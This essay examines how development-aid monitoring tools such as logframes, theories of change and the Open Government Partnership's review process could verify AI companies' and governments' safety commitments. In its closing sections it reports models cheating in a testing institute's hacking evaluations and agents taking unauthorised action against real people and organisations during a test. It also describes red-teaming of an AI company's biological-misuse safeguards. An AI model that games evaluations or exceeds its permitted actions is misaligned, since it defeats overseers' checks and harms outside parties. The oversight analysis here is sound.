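# Using results-based monitoring from development aid to verify AI safety commitments

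## Results-based monitoring and the AI safety commitments it would track

Results-based monitoring means regularly checking a programme against results stated in advance, as well as against the money spent and the work done. It comes from development aid, where a donor government pays an organisation to work in a distant country, usually cannot watch the work, and still has to tell its taxpayers whether the money did any good. Donors have been building tools for this since about 1970 and have learned a good deal about how those tools go wrong.

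AI safety commitments raise much the same difficulty. A commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do, or not do, something for AI safety, whether voluntary or backed by law. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. The companies hold most of the evidence on whether they kept these promises. The aid tools may or may not work for such promises, and explaining why requires some terms from aid.

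### The results chain and the logframe

Suppose a donor wants fewer children in one district to die of measles. It buys vaccines, the health service staffs clinics, and nurses vaccinate children. Fewer children then catch the disease and, after a few years, fewer die. Aid workers call this sequence a results chain. The money and the vaccines are inputs, while staffing the clinics and running vaccination days are activities. Vaccinated children are the output, which is what the responsible party directly produces. The drop in infections is an outcome, a change in behaviour or conditions that the output should bring about, and the drop in deaths is the impact.

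A standard reference for these terms is the OECD and IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). (The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries that includes the main donors; the IsDB is the Islamic Development Bank.) By its definition, outputs are within the control of the team doing the work, unlike outcomes and impacts. But the line between outputs and outcomes can be blurry. Nurses cannot vaccinate children whose parents stay at home, so someone could reasonably count "children vaccinated" as an outcome and "vaccination days held" as the output. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur 1993) reports that officials in Britain's aid ministry had this sort of trouble in the 1980s.

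A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why an action should lead to a result, including the assumptions at each link. In the measles case, the assumptions are that the vaccine stays cold enough to work, that parents bring their children, and that measles is what kills the children. A logframe, short for logical framework, sets out the same reasoning in a table. Each row is a level of the results chain, and the columns give the result, its indicator, its means of verification and the assumptions.

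An indicator is the observable fact or number by which people judge whether a result came about. OECD/IsDB call it "always approximate only", and it needs interpretation even when the figure is accurate. The baseline is the indicator's value at the start, and the target is the value promised by a stated date. The means of verification is the source and method that establish the value. With invented figures, the measles logframe might look like this:

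| Result | Indicator, baseline and target | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: fewer children die of measles | Measles deaths under age five: 120 a year in 2026, 40 a year by 2030 | Death registers and a household survey | The health service keeps the clinics open after the grant ends |
| Outcome: fewer children catch measles | Cases: 3,000 a year in 2026, 900 a year by 2029 | Hospital and laboratory records | Hunger does not worsen and make the remaining cases deadlier |
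| Output: children vaccinated | Two-year-olds with both doses: 55% in 2026, 90% by 2028 | Clinic records and a check of vaccination cards | The vaccine stays cold enough to work |
| Inputs and activities: vaccines bought, clinics staffed | Doses and nurses: none in 2026, 60,000 doses and 40 nurses by 2027 | Invoices and payroll | Parents bring their children |

Read from the bottom up, the table is a series of hypotheses. If the donor supplies vaccines and nurses, and parents bring their children, then the clinics will vaccinate the children, and so on to the top. *The Logical Framework* (Practical Concepts Incorporated, 1979), by the consultants who designed the logframe, explains the table this way and shows how to make a vague assumption precise. In its example of a rice project, "rainfall supply adequate" becomes ten inches of rain between May and October each year, which anyone with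 a rain gauge can check.

They also used the table to divide responsibility. A project manager is responsible for producing the outputs and must explain any failure to do so. For the result one level above, the manager only has to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve it.

### How donors came to require it

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the American government's main aid agency until 2025, hired the consultants to review how it evaluated its projects. They found plans so vague that evaluators had no clear definition of success to compare with what happened. Managers justified their projects by the ultimate benefits, but so much was outside their control that they ended up accepting responsibility for no results. Evaluations had turned into arguments because, without agreed targets, evaluators relied on their own ideas of good and bad.

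The logframe was a response to all this. Its main architects, Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, borrowed from the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. USAID tested it in 1970 and introduced it in 30 country programmes over that year and the next. From 1971, according to MacArthur, USAID staff had to include the table before a technical assistance project could be submitted for final approval, and from 1974 the agency used it for every type of project. Canada's aid agency tested it in 1974 and decided a year later to apply it worldwide. Britain made it mandatory in 1985, and the German agency GTZ made a more elaborate version compulsory in 1986. The World Bank resisted it, fearing a "recipe" that could become an intellectual straitjacket, but was using it by 2012, according to USAID's *The Logical Framework* (2012).

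Because the logframe was compulsory, many officials designed the project first and filled in the table last, copying from a report they had already written. MacArthur quotes a British reviewer, Cracknell, who thought an agency would do better to drop the logframe than to use it like that. Tables also went out of date. In 1984, USAID reviewed 263 of its project evaluations and found many cases in which the original assumptions had stopped being relevant after a few years and nobody had changed them.

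### Whether a promise was kept, and whether it helped

Monitoring, evaluation and verification are easily confused. Monitoring means continuously collecting data on chosen indicators and comparing them with targets. Evaluation is an occasional, deeper judgement of whether a programme worked and why, often made at its midpoint or end. Verification is narrower than either and means establishing from evidence whether a particular claim is true. Suppose a clinic reports 4,000 vaccinations in March. A monitor records the figure and notes that it is below target. A verifier checks vaccination cards in the villages. Two years later, an evaluator tries to find out whether measles declined and whether the vaccine was the reason.

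AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Such a test is one step in a company's safety programme and does not establish whether the programme works.

A commitment is verifiable when someone other than the party that made it can establish from evidence whether that party kept it. A company may know that it ran the tests it promised, but its promise is unverifiable if outsiders cannot establish this from evidence.

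A company can verifiably keep a safety commitment without reducing risk. It can publish its safety policy on the promised day even if nothing in the policy would ever change a decision, just as a clinic can hit its vaccination target in a district where malaria is killing the children. Risk may also fall because of something a government did, in the same year that the company broke its word. Whether a commitment was kept and whether it reduced risk therefore need separate evidence. Keeping a commitment is mostly a matter of activities and outputs, which documents, logs or an inspection can often verify. Risk reduction belongs to outcomes and impact, and judging it requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. Aid planners were familiar with the confusion between the two. MacArthur describes an "engineering" view of projects in which planners turned money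 into a road and never had to explain what the road was for.

### What companies and governments have promised

The oldest current promises are pledges companies made to governments. In 2023, several large technology companies signed voluntary AI principles championed by the White House, according to the law firm Freshfields, and researchers later scored each signatory. Companies made more specific commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, which the UK Government published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google and Samsung. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, they pledged to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They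 also promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but told reporters that formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul are themselves commitments. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Most frameworks set capability thresholds. Anthropic's, for instance, requires stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The contents of the frameworks vary. *Common Elements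 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development.

A company can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company argued that some of the old promises make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it added a duty to publish overall risk assessments.

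Governments also make promises to each other at the same summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the countries present mandated a series of scientific reports on AI risk. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February 2026. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each had a nominee on its advisory panel. The pledge to produce these reports is very easy to verify because anyone can download the output. It is much harder to tell whether the reports made any government's policy safer.

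Some safety commitments are now backed by law. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) three weeks before that date, and companies may choose to sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code, so it already does a large part of a monitor's job. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted by METR). The developer still writes its own commitments, but breaking them is now a breach of the law.

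### How many have signed and published

METR's December 2025 survey counted twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments, the original sixteen and four that joined later. Ten months after the deadline, twelve of them had published a safety framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A more generous count could reach fourteen by including IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

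Those totals are now a year old, and later evidence covers only revisions by companies already on the list. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The best available figures for late 2026 are therefore still that twenty companies signed and twelve published frameworks, though one or two more may have published since.

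Even a simple count can change when a report is summarized. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts "at least 12 companies" with frameworks, more than double the earlier number. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the same document, says twelve companies published frameworks "in 2025". This reads as if all the frameworks were new that year, but some were already two years old.

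The EU code has a different set of signatories. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission cautioned that some signatories may not appear on the list immediately. Mistral AI is on it, although it had no framework on METR's list. Meta has a framework but is missing from the code.

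### Where AI resembles aid, and where it does not

The best reason to borrow from aid is that in both fields the party doing the work also reports on it. A charity counts its own vaccinations and reports the figure to the donor. An AI company tests its own model, writes up the results and decides what to leave out. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a civil-society summary of the 2026 report, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. The 1969 complaints about aid also resemble problems in AI safety. "Safe enough" is as vague as the aid plans of that period, and a company can hardly be held responsible for the total risk from AI when its competitors produce much of it.

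MacArthur also argues that no logframe is neutral. A donor may list the host government's cooperation as an assumption, while the government would list it as an input and the donor's behaviour as an assumption. Similarly, an AI company that wrote its own logframe would probably list "competitors take similar care" as an assumption. In arguing for version 3.0, Anthropic came close to saying that this assumption had failed.

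Monitoring AI safety commitments differs from monitoring aid in serious ways, most obviously in how the work is funded. A donor who dislikes a report can hold back the next payment. Nobody pays AI companies for safety in instalments, and their investors and customers are mostly paying for something else. A monitor of AI companies therefore has to rely on publicity, access to markets or statutory penalties.

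There are also very few companies. USAID could look for patterns across 263 evaluations, whereas AI has only twenty signatories and twelve frameworks, which differ in what they promise. That is too few for statistical analysis, and there are hardly any similar companies without commitments to serve as a comparison group. However, the small number means a single team can read every framework in full.

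AI safety commitments also change quickly. A vaccination programme can keep the same target for five years because measles changes little, but METR's December 2025 survey describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and version 3.0 came out two months later. Aid projects have had a milder form of this problem. Britain's ministry separated "blueprint" projects, such as a building, from "process" projects, which are meant to be replanned periodically, and it accepted having several successive logframes on file for one project. The donor took part in those revisions, however, whereas an AI company can usually revise its framework alone.

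The hardest difference is that the disasters most safety frameworks address, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, have not happened. Health services count measles deaths every year, so they can see when deaths fall. The count of these disasters starts at zero and will stay there until the first one happens, whether or not the commitments have any effect. A monitor therefore has to look lower down the results chain, at tests and safeguards, but CADE reports that tests run before a model's release do not always predict how it behaves in the world.

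## Rewriting a commitment so that it can be checked

Before anyone collects evidence about a commitment, someone has to decide whether the statement could turn out to be false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes a statement by xAI that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". No inspection could show this to be untrue, because a company has considered safety whether it discussed it for ten minutes or delayed a release for a year. Microsoft's promise to re-evaluate its models at least every six months can be checked, because a nine-month gap in its records would show that it broke the promise.

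A simple way to test a commitment is to list, before looking at any evidence, what would show that the company had broken it. If nobody can write such a list, or if the company's lawyer and its fiercest critic would write different ones, the commitment needs rewriting.

### How the Open Government Partnership tests a promise

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) has years of experience with a test like this. Governments that join it promise reforms to make themselves more open, such as publishing contracts or registering the real owners of companies. By 2021 it had 78 member countries and 76 local governments, which had made more than 4,500 commitments. Joining is voluntary and governments have a large say in what they promise, so their position is fairly similar to that of AI companies. OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) hires researchers to check the promises. The IRM is part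 of OGP's support unit but answers to a separate panel of experts.

The Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025) sets out five ratings:

| When | Rating | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| A government submits its plan | Verifiability | Yes or no |
| | Relevance to open government | Yes or no |
| | Potential for results | Unclear, modest or substantial |
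| The plan period ends | Completion | No evidence available, not started, limited, substantial or complete |
| | Early results | None notable, moderate or significant |

To judge verifiability, the researcher asks whether the commitment's objectives and actions are clear enough and include activities that someone could objectively verify. If not, the IRM treats the commitment as not reviewable and assesses it no further. A promise to "promote a culture of openness" would probably fail this test, while a promise to put every road-building contract on a public website by June 2027 would pass.

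The website might still be of little use, so the IRM rates potential for results separately. It gives websites, data releases and pilot projects as examples of "modest" potential. A commitment with "substantial" potential has to produce binding changes across government, such as a law that makes every ministry publish its contracts. After the plan ends, the IRM rates completion, which covers outputs (whether the contracts are on the website), and early results, which cover outcomes (whether officials now work differently). It does not rate impact. Foti explains in *Open Government Partnership (OGP) by the Numbers* that the IRM reports too soon after implementation and that linking outcomes to impacts is inherently difficult.

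OGP started rating the potential of commitments because of its first round of plans. *OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez, 2021) reports that more than half of those commitments would have had minimal effect even if governments had carried them out in full. Many were cosmetic upgrades or website redesigns, and governments had finished some of them before the plan began.

Falla Lopez also reviewed nearly 200 national plans from 2012 to 2020. The share of verifiable commitments had risen to 96%. Governments fully or substantially completed about two-thirds of commitments by the end of the plan, and about one in five led to significant changes in government practice. Only about 7% had the potential to transform business as usual. So almost every commitment is verifiable, but that doesn't indicate that it will achieve much.

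The one-in-five figure is an undercount, since the IRM only looks at changes within the plan period. For example, Nigeria promised a register of companies' real owners in its 2017–2019 plan but created the legal framework in 2020, too late to count. Staff of the Open Government Partnership (OGP) also wrote the review, so OGP was partly assessing itself. Results vary a lot between countries. In May 2026, OGP reported that the Dominican Republic had completed or substantially completed eight of its ten commitments, while Malta's plan had limited completion and no significant early results.

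The Open Government Partnership (OGP) changed its rules on 4 February 2026. *Updating OGP's Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026) still requires commitments to be verifiable. OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) tested this when it reviewed plans. But as of July 2026, it had paused reviews of plans received after the rule change while it revised its methods, according to the *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26*.

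### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The closest equivalent for AI companies is a study that Stelling and colleagues did at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks. Scores range from 0% for a company that never mentions the subject to 100% for one that deals with it in exemplary detail. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

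Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which version 3.0 has since replaced. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 51%, so most companies could more than double their scores by copying what competitors have already published.

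Companies could improve most by copying each other in governance, which covers things like risk officers, board committees and audits. Their combined best practices score 75% in this area, while the median score is 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practices score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

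The 18% isn't comparable with OGP's 96%. The IRM's figure is the share of commitments that someone could check, while SaferAI's scores mostly reflect how fully a company covers a subject, measured against an ideal that the researchers call aspirational. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

They also found, more usefully for verification, that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether it pauses, considers pausing and decides not to, or never considers it at all. "As appropriate" is slightly better, because the company would break its word if its executives thought a pause appropriate and did not order one. But only the executives know what they thought, so an outsider still cannot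 check. Words like "severe" and "acceptable" are similarly hard to check when companies use them to describe how much risk they will tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

The researchers gave discretionary language lower scores than firm commitments, but a high score does not guarantee that a commitment can be checked. Google DeepMind, which was the most explicit about monitoring whether safeguards still work after release, got the highest score for it (75%) with a sentence that only says what "may" happen. That sentence would have failed a yes-or-no test like the IRM's.

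Some commitments also became weaker when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research used to give a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its pause commitment. They add that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, and that outsiders would have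 trouble telling.

The study's biggest limit is that it scores what companies write, not what they do. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A careful company that publishes little can also score lower than a careless one that writes well. This limit may partly explain why companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, since they may be under less pressure to carry out what they write.

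Other researchers have proposed ways to grade the frameworks, and some have scored companies on the White House pledges with 30 indicators. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Several concern whether the company is likely to follow its framework, for example whether it has the staff and money and whether anyone is clearly responsible. The standard for wording is high, because a framework should be complete enough for outsiders to implement, much as scientists should be able to repeat an experiment. Alaga and his colleagues accept that many of their criteria are abstract and that graders may disagree. They also offer no sample commitments, so a company could learn from its grades what to improve but would have to work out the new wording itself.

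### A vague sentence rewritten

In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that "safety cases and mitigations may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This is a good sentence to practise rewriting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Post-market monitoring means watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release. Google DeepMind may have reworded the sentence since, but many frameworks have similar sentences.

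Changing "may" to "will" is not enough to make the commitment checkable. "We will update our safety cases if monitoring shows it to be necessary" still lets the company decide what is necessary. It also sets no deadline and does not name who decides. Nor does it define an update, so correcting a spelling mistake would arguably count.

To be checkable, the sentence needs an actor, an action, a trigger, a date and the evidence that would settle the matter. Companies have already written down much of what is needed. Version 2.0 of the same framework named an AGI Safety Council, and it listed misuse incidents and continued testing among the things that monitoring should draw on. Microsoft's six-month interval can serve as a backstop. With an invented deadline of 30 days, the result might be:

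> The AGI Safety Council will review a released model's safety case within 30 days of receiving a report that someone has used the model for a harm the safety case covers, or that a tester has bypassed a safeguard the safety case relies on. The Council will also review every safety case at least every six months. By the end of each review, it will either issue a revised safety case or sign a statement explaining why the old one still holds. Each January and July, Google DeepMind will give an outside auditor all such reports, a dated log of reviews and decisions, and every version of the safety case.

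| Part | Original | Rewritten | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody named | The AGI Safety Council | Another group made the decision |
| Action | An update of any kind | A revised safety case or a signed statement | A review that produced neither |
| Trigger | "If deemed necessary" | A report of misuse or of a beaten safeguard, or six months since the last review | A report with no review after it |
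| Date | None | 30 days after a report | A decision on day 31 or later |
| Evidence | None | Reports, log and safety cases, sent to an auditor twice a year | The auditor did not get them |

Suppose an outside tester reports on 3 March that a safeguard has failed. The Council then has until 2 April to make a decision. If the auditor checks in July and finds the tester's report but no decision dated 2 April or earlier, Google DeepMind has broken its commitment. The auditor can establish this without judging whether the model is dangerous.

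The trigger is the arrival of a report, because a company could avoid a trigger such as "a confirmed incident" by never confirming anything. Outside testers can also keep copies of what they sent, which makes it harder for a report to go missing. Some reports will be mistaken or silly, but the Council can deal with those in a short signed statement.

The rewritten commitment is much easier to verify than the original, but it may not do much for safety. The Council could keep it by signing the same statement every six months without thinking. The IRM would probably judge the commitment verifiable but might well rate its potential for results as modest.

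### Whether precise promises are smaller promises

Companies might respond to this sort of editing by promising less. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a company faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, but a precise commitment is presumably easier to violate than a vague one. xAI looks like an example. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, though this does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

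OGP's data also seem to support the objection, but only weakly. As verifiability rose, the share of commitments with moderate or transformative potential fell from 55% to 41%. Falla Lopez found that the fall was not statistically significant, and part of it may have come from the IRM judging potential more strictly after 2015. If governments had been choosing easier promises so that they could keep them, completion should have risen by a similar amount, and it did not. The first round of plans also counts against the objection, because its commitments were less verifiable on the whole and more than half would have achieved very little.

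Still, governments can write promises that are both checkable and trivial. In *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, a post to an open-government mailing list, Schuman (2025) complains that the United States met many of its objectives, but that these were largely tasks the government had already set itself. Better wording would not have fixed this. It helps to publish a separate rating of how much a promise would achieve if kept, as the IRM did, so that readers can see when a promise is small. It also helps if someone other than the company decides what the framework must cover, as the EU's code does for its signatories, because the company then has less room to avoid a fine by leaving a subject out.

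A precise promise can also commit a company to the wrong practice. This is a serious worry in AI, where a test that was hard for models one year may be useless the next. Stelling and colleagues think discretionary wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. They are more concerned about it when regulators and the public want to hold the company to what it wrote.

The best reply is to be precise about the procedure and leave the method open. The rewritten sentence above fixes who must look at the safety case, when, and what they must produce, but doesn't prescribe a particular test or safeguard. The Open Government Partnership (OGP) did something similar with its own rules after members complained that its fixed two- and four-year plans were too rigid. According to its *FAQs on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026), governments can now choose any length from one to six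 years and amend a commitment midway, if they first agree the change with the group that represents civil society. But each commitment still needs start and end dates and must follow OGP's template.

In some areas, no established safeguard exists for a company to commit to. Google DeepMind, for example, says it is "actively researching approaches" to the risk of losing control of an AI system. If it committed to a particular safeguard now, it might be unable to keep that commitment, which is why Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung would have graders ask whether the necessary science exists yet. The company could instead commit to publishing, by a stated date, which approaches it tried and how each performed in tests.

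## Setting out how a commitment is supposed to reduce risk

An auditor could confirm that Google DeepMind had kept the rewritten commitment without knowing why reviewing a safety case should make anyone safer. A theory of change sets out that reasoning. Carol Weiss, an American evaluation researcher, argued for the method in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (Weiss 1995). She was writing about programmes that tried to reduce poverty in whole neighbourhoods by working on schools, health care, housing and jobs at once. Evaluators of earlier programmes had measured outcomes such as school attendance and unemployment but had seldom checked the programmes' assumptions, so new programmes often started from the same untested ideas.

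One of Weiss's examples is a scheme that trains disadvantaged young people for work. She lists fifteen steps, though the scheme seems to have only two, training and then a job. Young people have to hear about the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to teach useful skills, jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, and employers have to hire the trainees and keep them. If each step had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all fifteen would work less than half the time. Weiss reports that even the best of these schemes raised employment by only about 5 to 10 percent.

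### Working back from the result

To build a theory of change, a planner starts with the end result and asks what would have to be true just before it. For young people to be in steady work, employers must have hired them. For that to happen, there must be vacancies, and the trainees must have the skills to fill them. The planner continues until the chain reaches something the programme itself does, such as running a course. A planner who starts from the course will probably list the good things it might lead to, and may overlook a lack of vacancies.

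Each link then needs an assumption and an observation that would show the link had failed. The assumption "employers will hire trainees" looks wrong if trainees pass their final test but are still unemployed six months later. If they fail the test, the problem is earlier, in the teaching or attendance. An evaluator who knew only the final employment rate could not tell these problems apart, although they need different remedies.

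Writing down rival theories also helps. Weiss suggests several other causes of youth unemployment, including a shortage of entry-level jobs and a lack of child care or transport. If the real cause is the shortage of jobs, better training may only change who gets hired.

A logframe records the same chain but leaves out most of the reasons. One assumption in the measles example is that parents bring their children, but the table has no room to explain why parents who used to stay away would come now, or what evidence supports this. A logframe also runs in a single line from bottom to top, while a theory of change can branch. Still, both tools set out hypotheses, so they differ less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A blog post written after a seminar at DFID, Britain's aid ministry, was titled *Theories of change = logframes on steroids?* (Green 2012).

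Weiss later distinguished implementation theory, which covers whether people carry out a programme properly, from programme theory, which covers why doing so should produce the result. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an essay on her work, points out that staff can do everything right and get good results for reasons the designers never thought of. For AI commitments, implementation theory covers whether a company or government kept its promise, and programme theory covers whether keeping it reduced risk.

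### How theories of change go wrong

DFID began formally using theories of change in 2010 and soon commissioned a review of how aid organisations used them. The *Review of the Use of ‘Theory of Change’ in International Development* (Vogel 2012) found that the method needs critical reflection as well as logic, and that it works best when funders keep it flexible and do not prescribe it.

When a funder demands a diagram, applicants may draw it after they already have a plan and a budget. They can then easily choose assumptions that make the plan look sensible, much as British officials used to fill in their logframes last. One warning sign is a theory that includes no rival explanations and no link that anybody is worried about.

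Other organisations draw a diagram and then ignore it. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations that were supposed to test a programme's theory, and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to it. Since these were published examples of the method, ordinary practice may well be worse. But at least one of the evaluations usefully identified unnecessary parts of a programme. Rogers's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, written ten years after a 1997 article by Weiss, found that the method had become commonplace but that evaluators often used it simplistically.

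A theory can also be too general to be proven wrong. The neighbourhood programmes that Weiss studied seemed to assume that about half a million dollars a year would make a significant difference to a community, and almost any improvement could count as support for this. Weiss broke the assumption down into more specific possibilities, such as that local agencies would cooperate in return for extra money, or that a board of prominent residents would have enough influence to make them cooperate. People could see the second idea fail if, for example, the board met for two years and no agency changed its services. The claim that independent testing makes AI safer needs to be broken down in the same way.

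### A public institute that tests models before release

Suppose a government pledges to run a public institute that tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, before companies release them. Britain has had such an institute since November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and says it receives £66 million a year. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the government's standards agency.

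The end result is less harm from AI. For testing to reduce harm, someone has to fix a dangerous model or delay it. That person must first learn what the testers found, the testers must have found the danger, and before any of this they must have had the model. Turned the right way up, the theory looks like this:

| Link | Assumption | What would show that the link had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies are willing to share models early, and their own government lets them | A company releases a major model that the institute never received |
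| A test that finds the danger | Testers can bring out everything the model is able to do | Someone discovers a serious flaw after release that the testers missed |
| Findings reach someone able to act | Whoever reads the findings has the authority to change the release | The release goes ahead before anyone with authority has read them |
| A fix or a delay | The company thinks the fix is worth the time and money | The company releases the model with a serious flaw it knew about |
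| Less harm | People who would misuse the model have no easy substitute | Attackers do the same damage with another model |

### Whether the institutes get access

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and until recently it could rely on goodwill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

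Then in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. It was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Britain was still running and funding its institute, and in that sense keeping its promise, but the first link in the chain had failed because of a US decision. A planner who had listed US government permission as an assumption would at least have known to watch for this.

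British politicians disagree about what the law should require of AI companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

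Access in the United States is also voluntary. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST did not name the models, so readers cannot tell from the total how many releases CAISI missed. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot check whether companies are following the framework until it is published.

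### Whether the tests find the danger

By December 2025, AISI's testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This shows that the tests can detect some dangers, but not how many they miss.

The answer could be quite a few. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent can use during a test changes its measured capability. A tester with a small budget may therefore conclude a model cannot do something that a richer attacker could make it do. AISI also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a score may not reflect the skill the testers meant to measure.

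Testing can also do harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation. The agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off, and had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed this, and the institute has since changed its security arrangements. The table above has no row for harm caused by the tests, a common omission when the people drawing up a theory favour the programme. The theory should include a branch for this harm, with its own assumption that the institute can contain the models it tests.

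### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The most detailed evidence on fixes comes from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It describes how AISI spent several months trying to get past the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its automated filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

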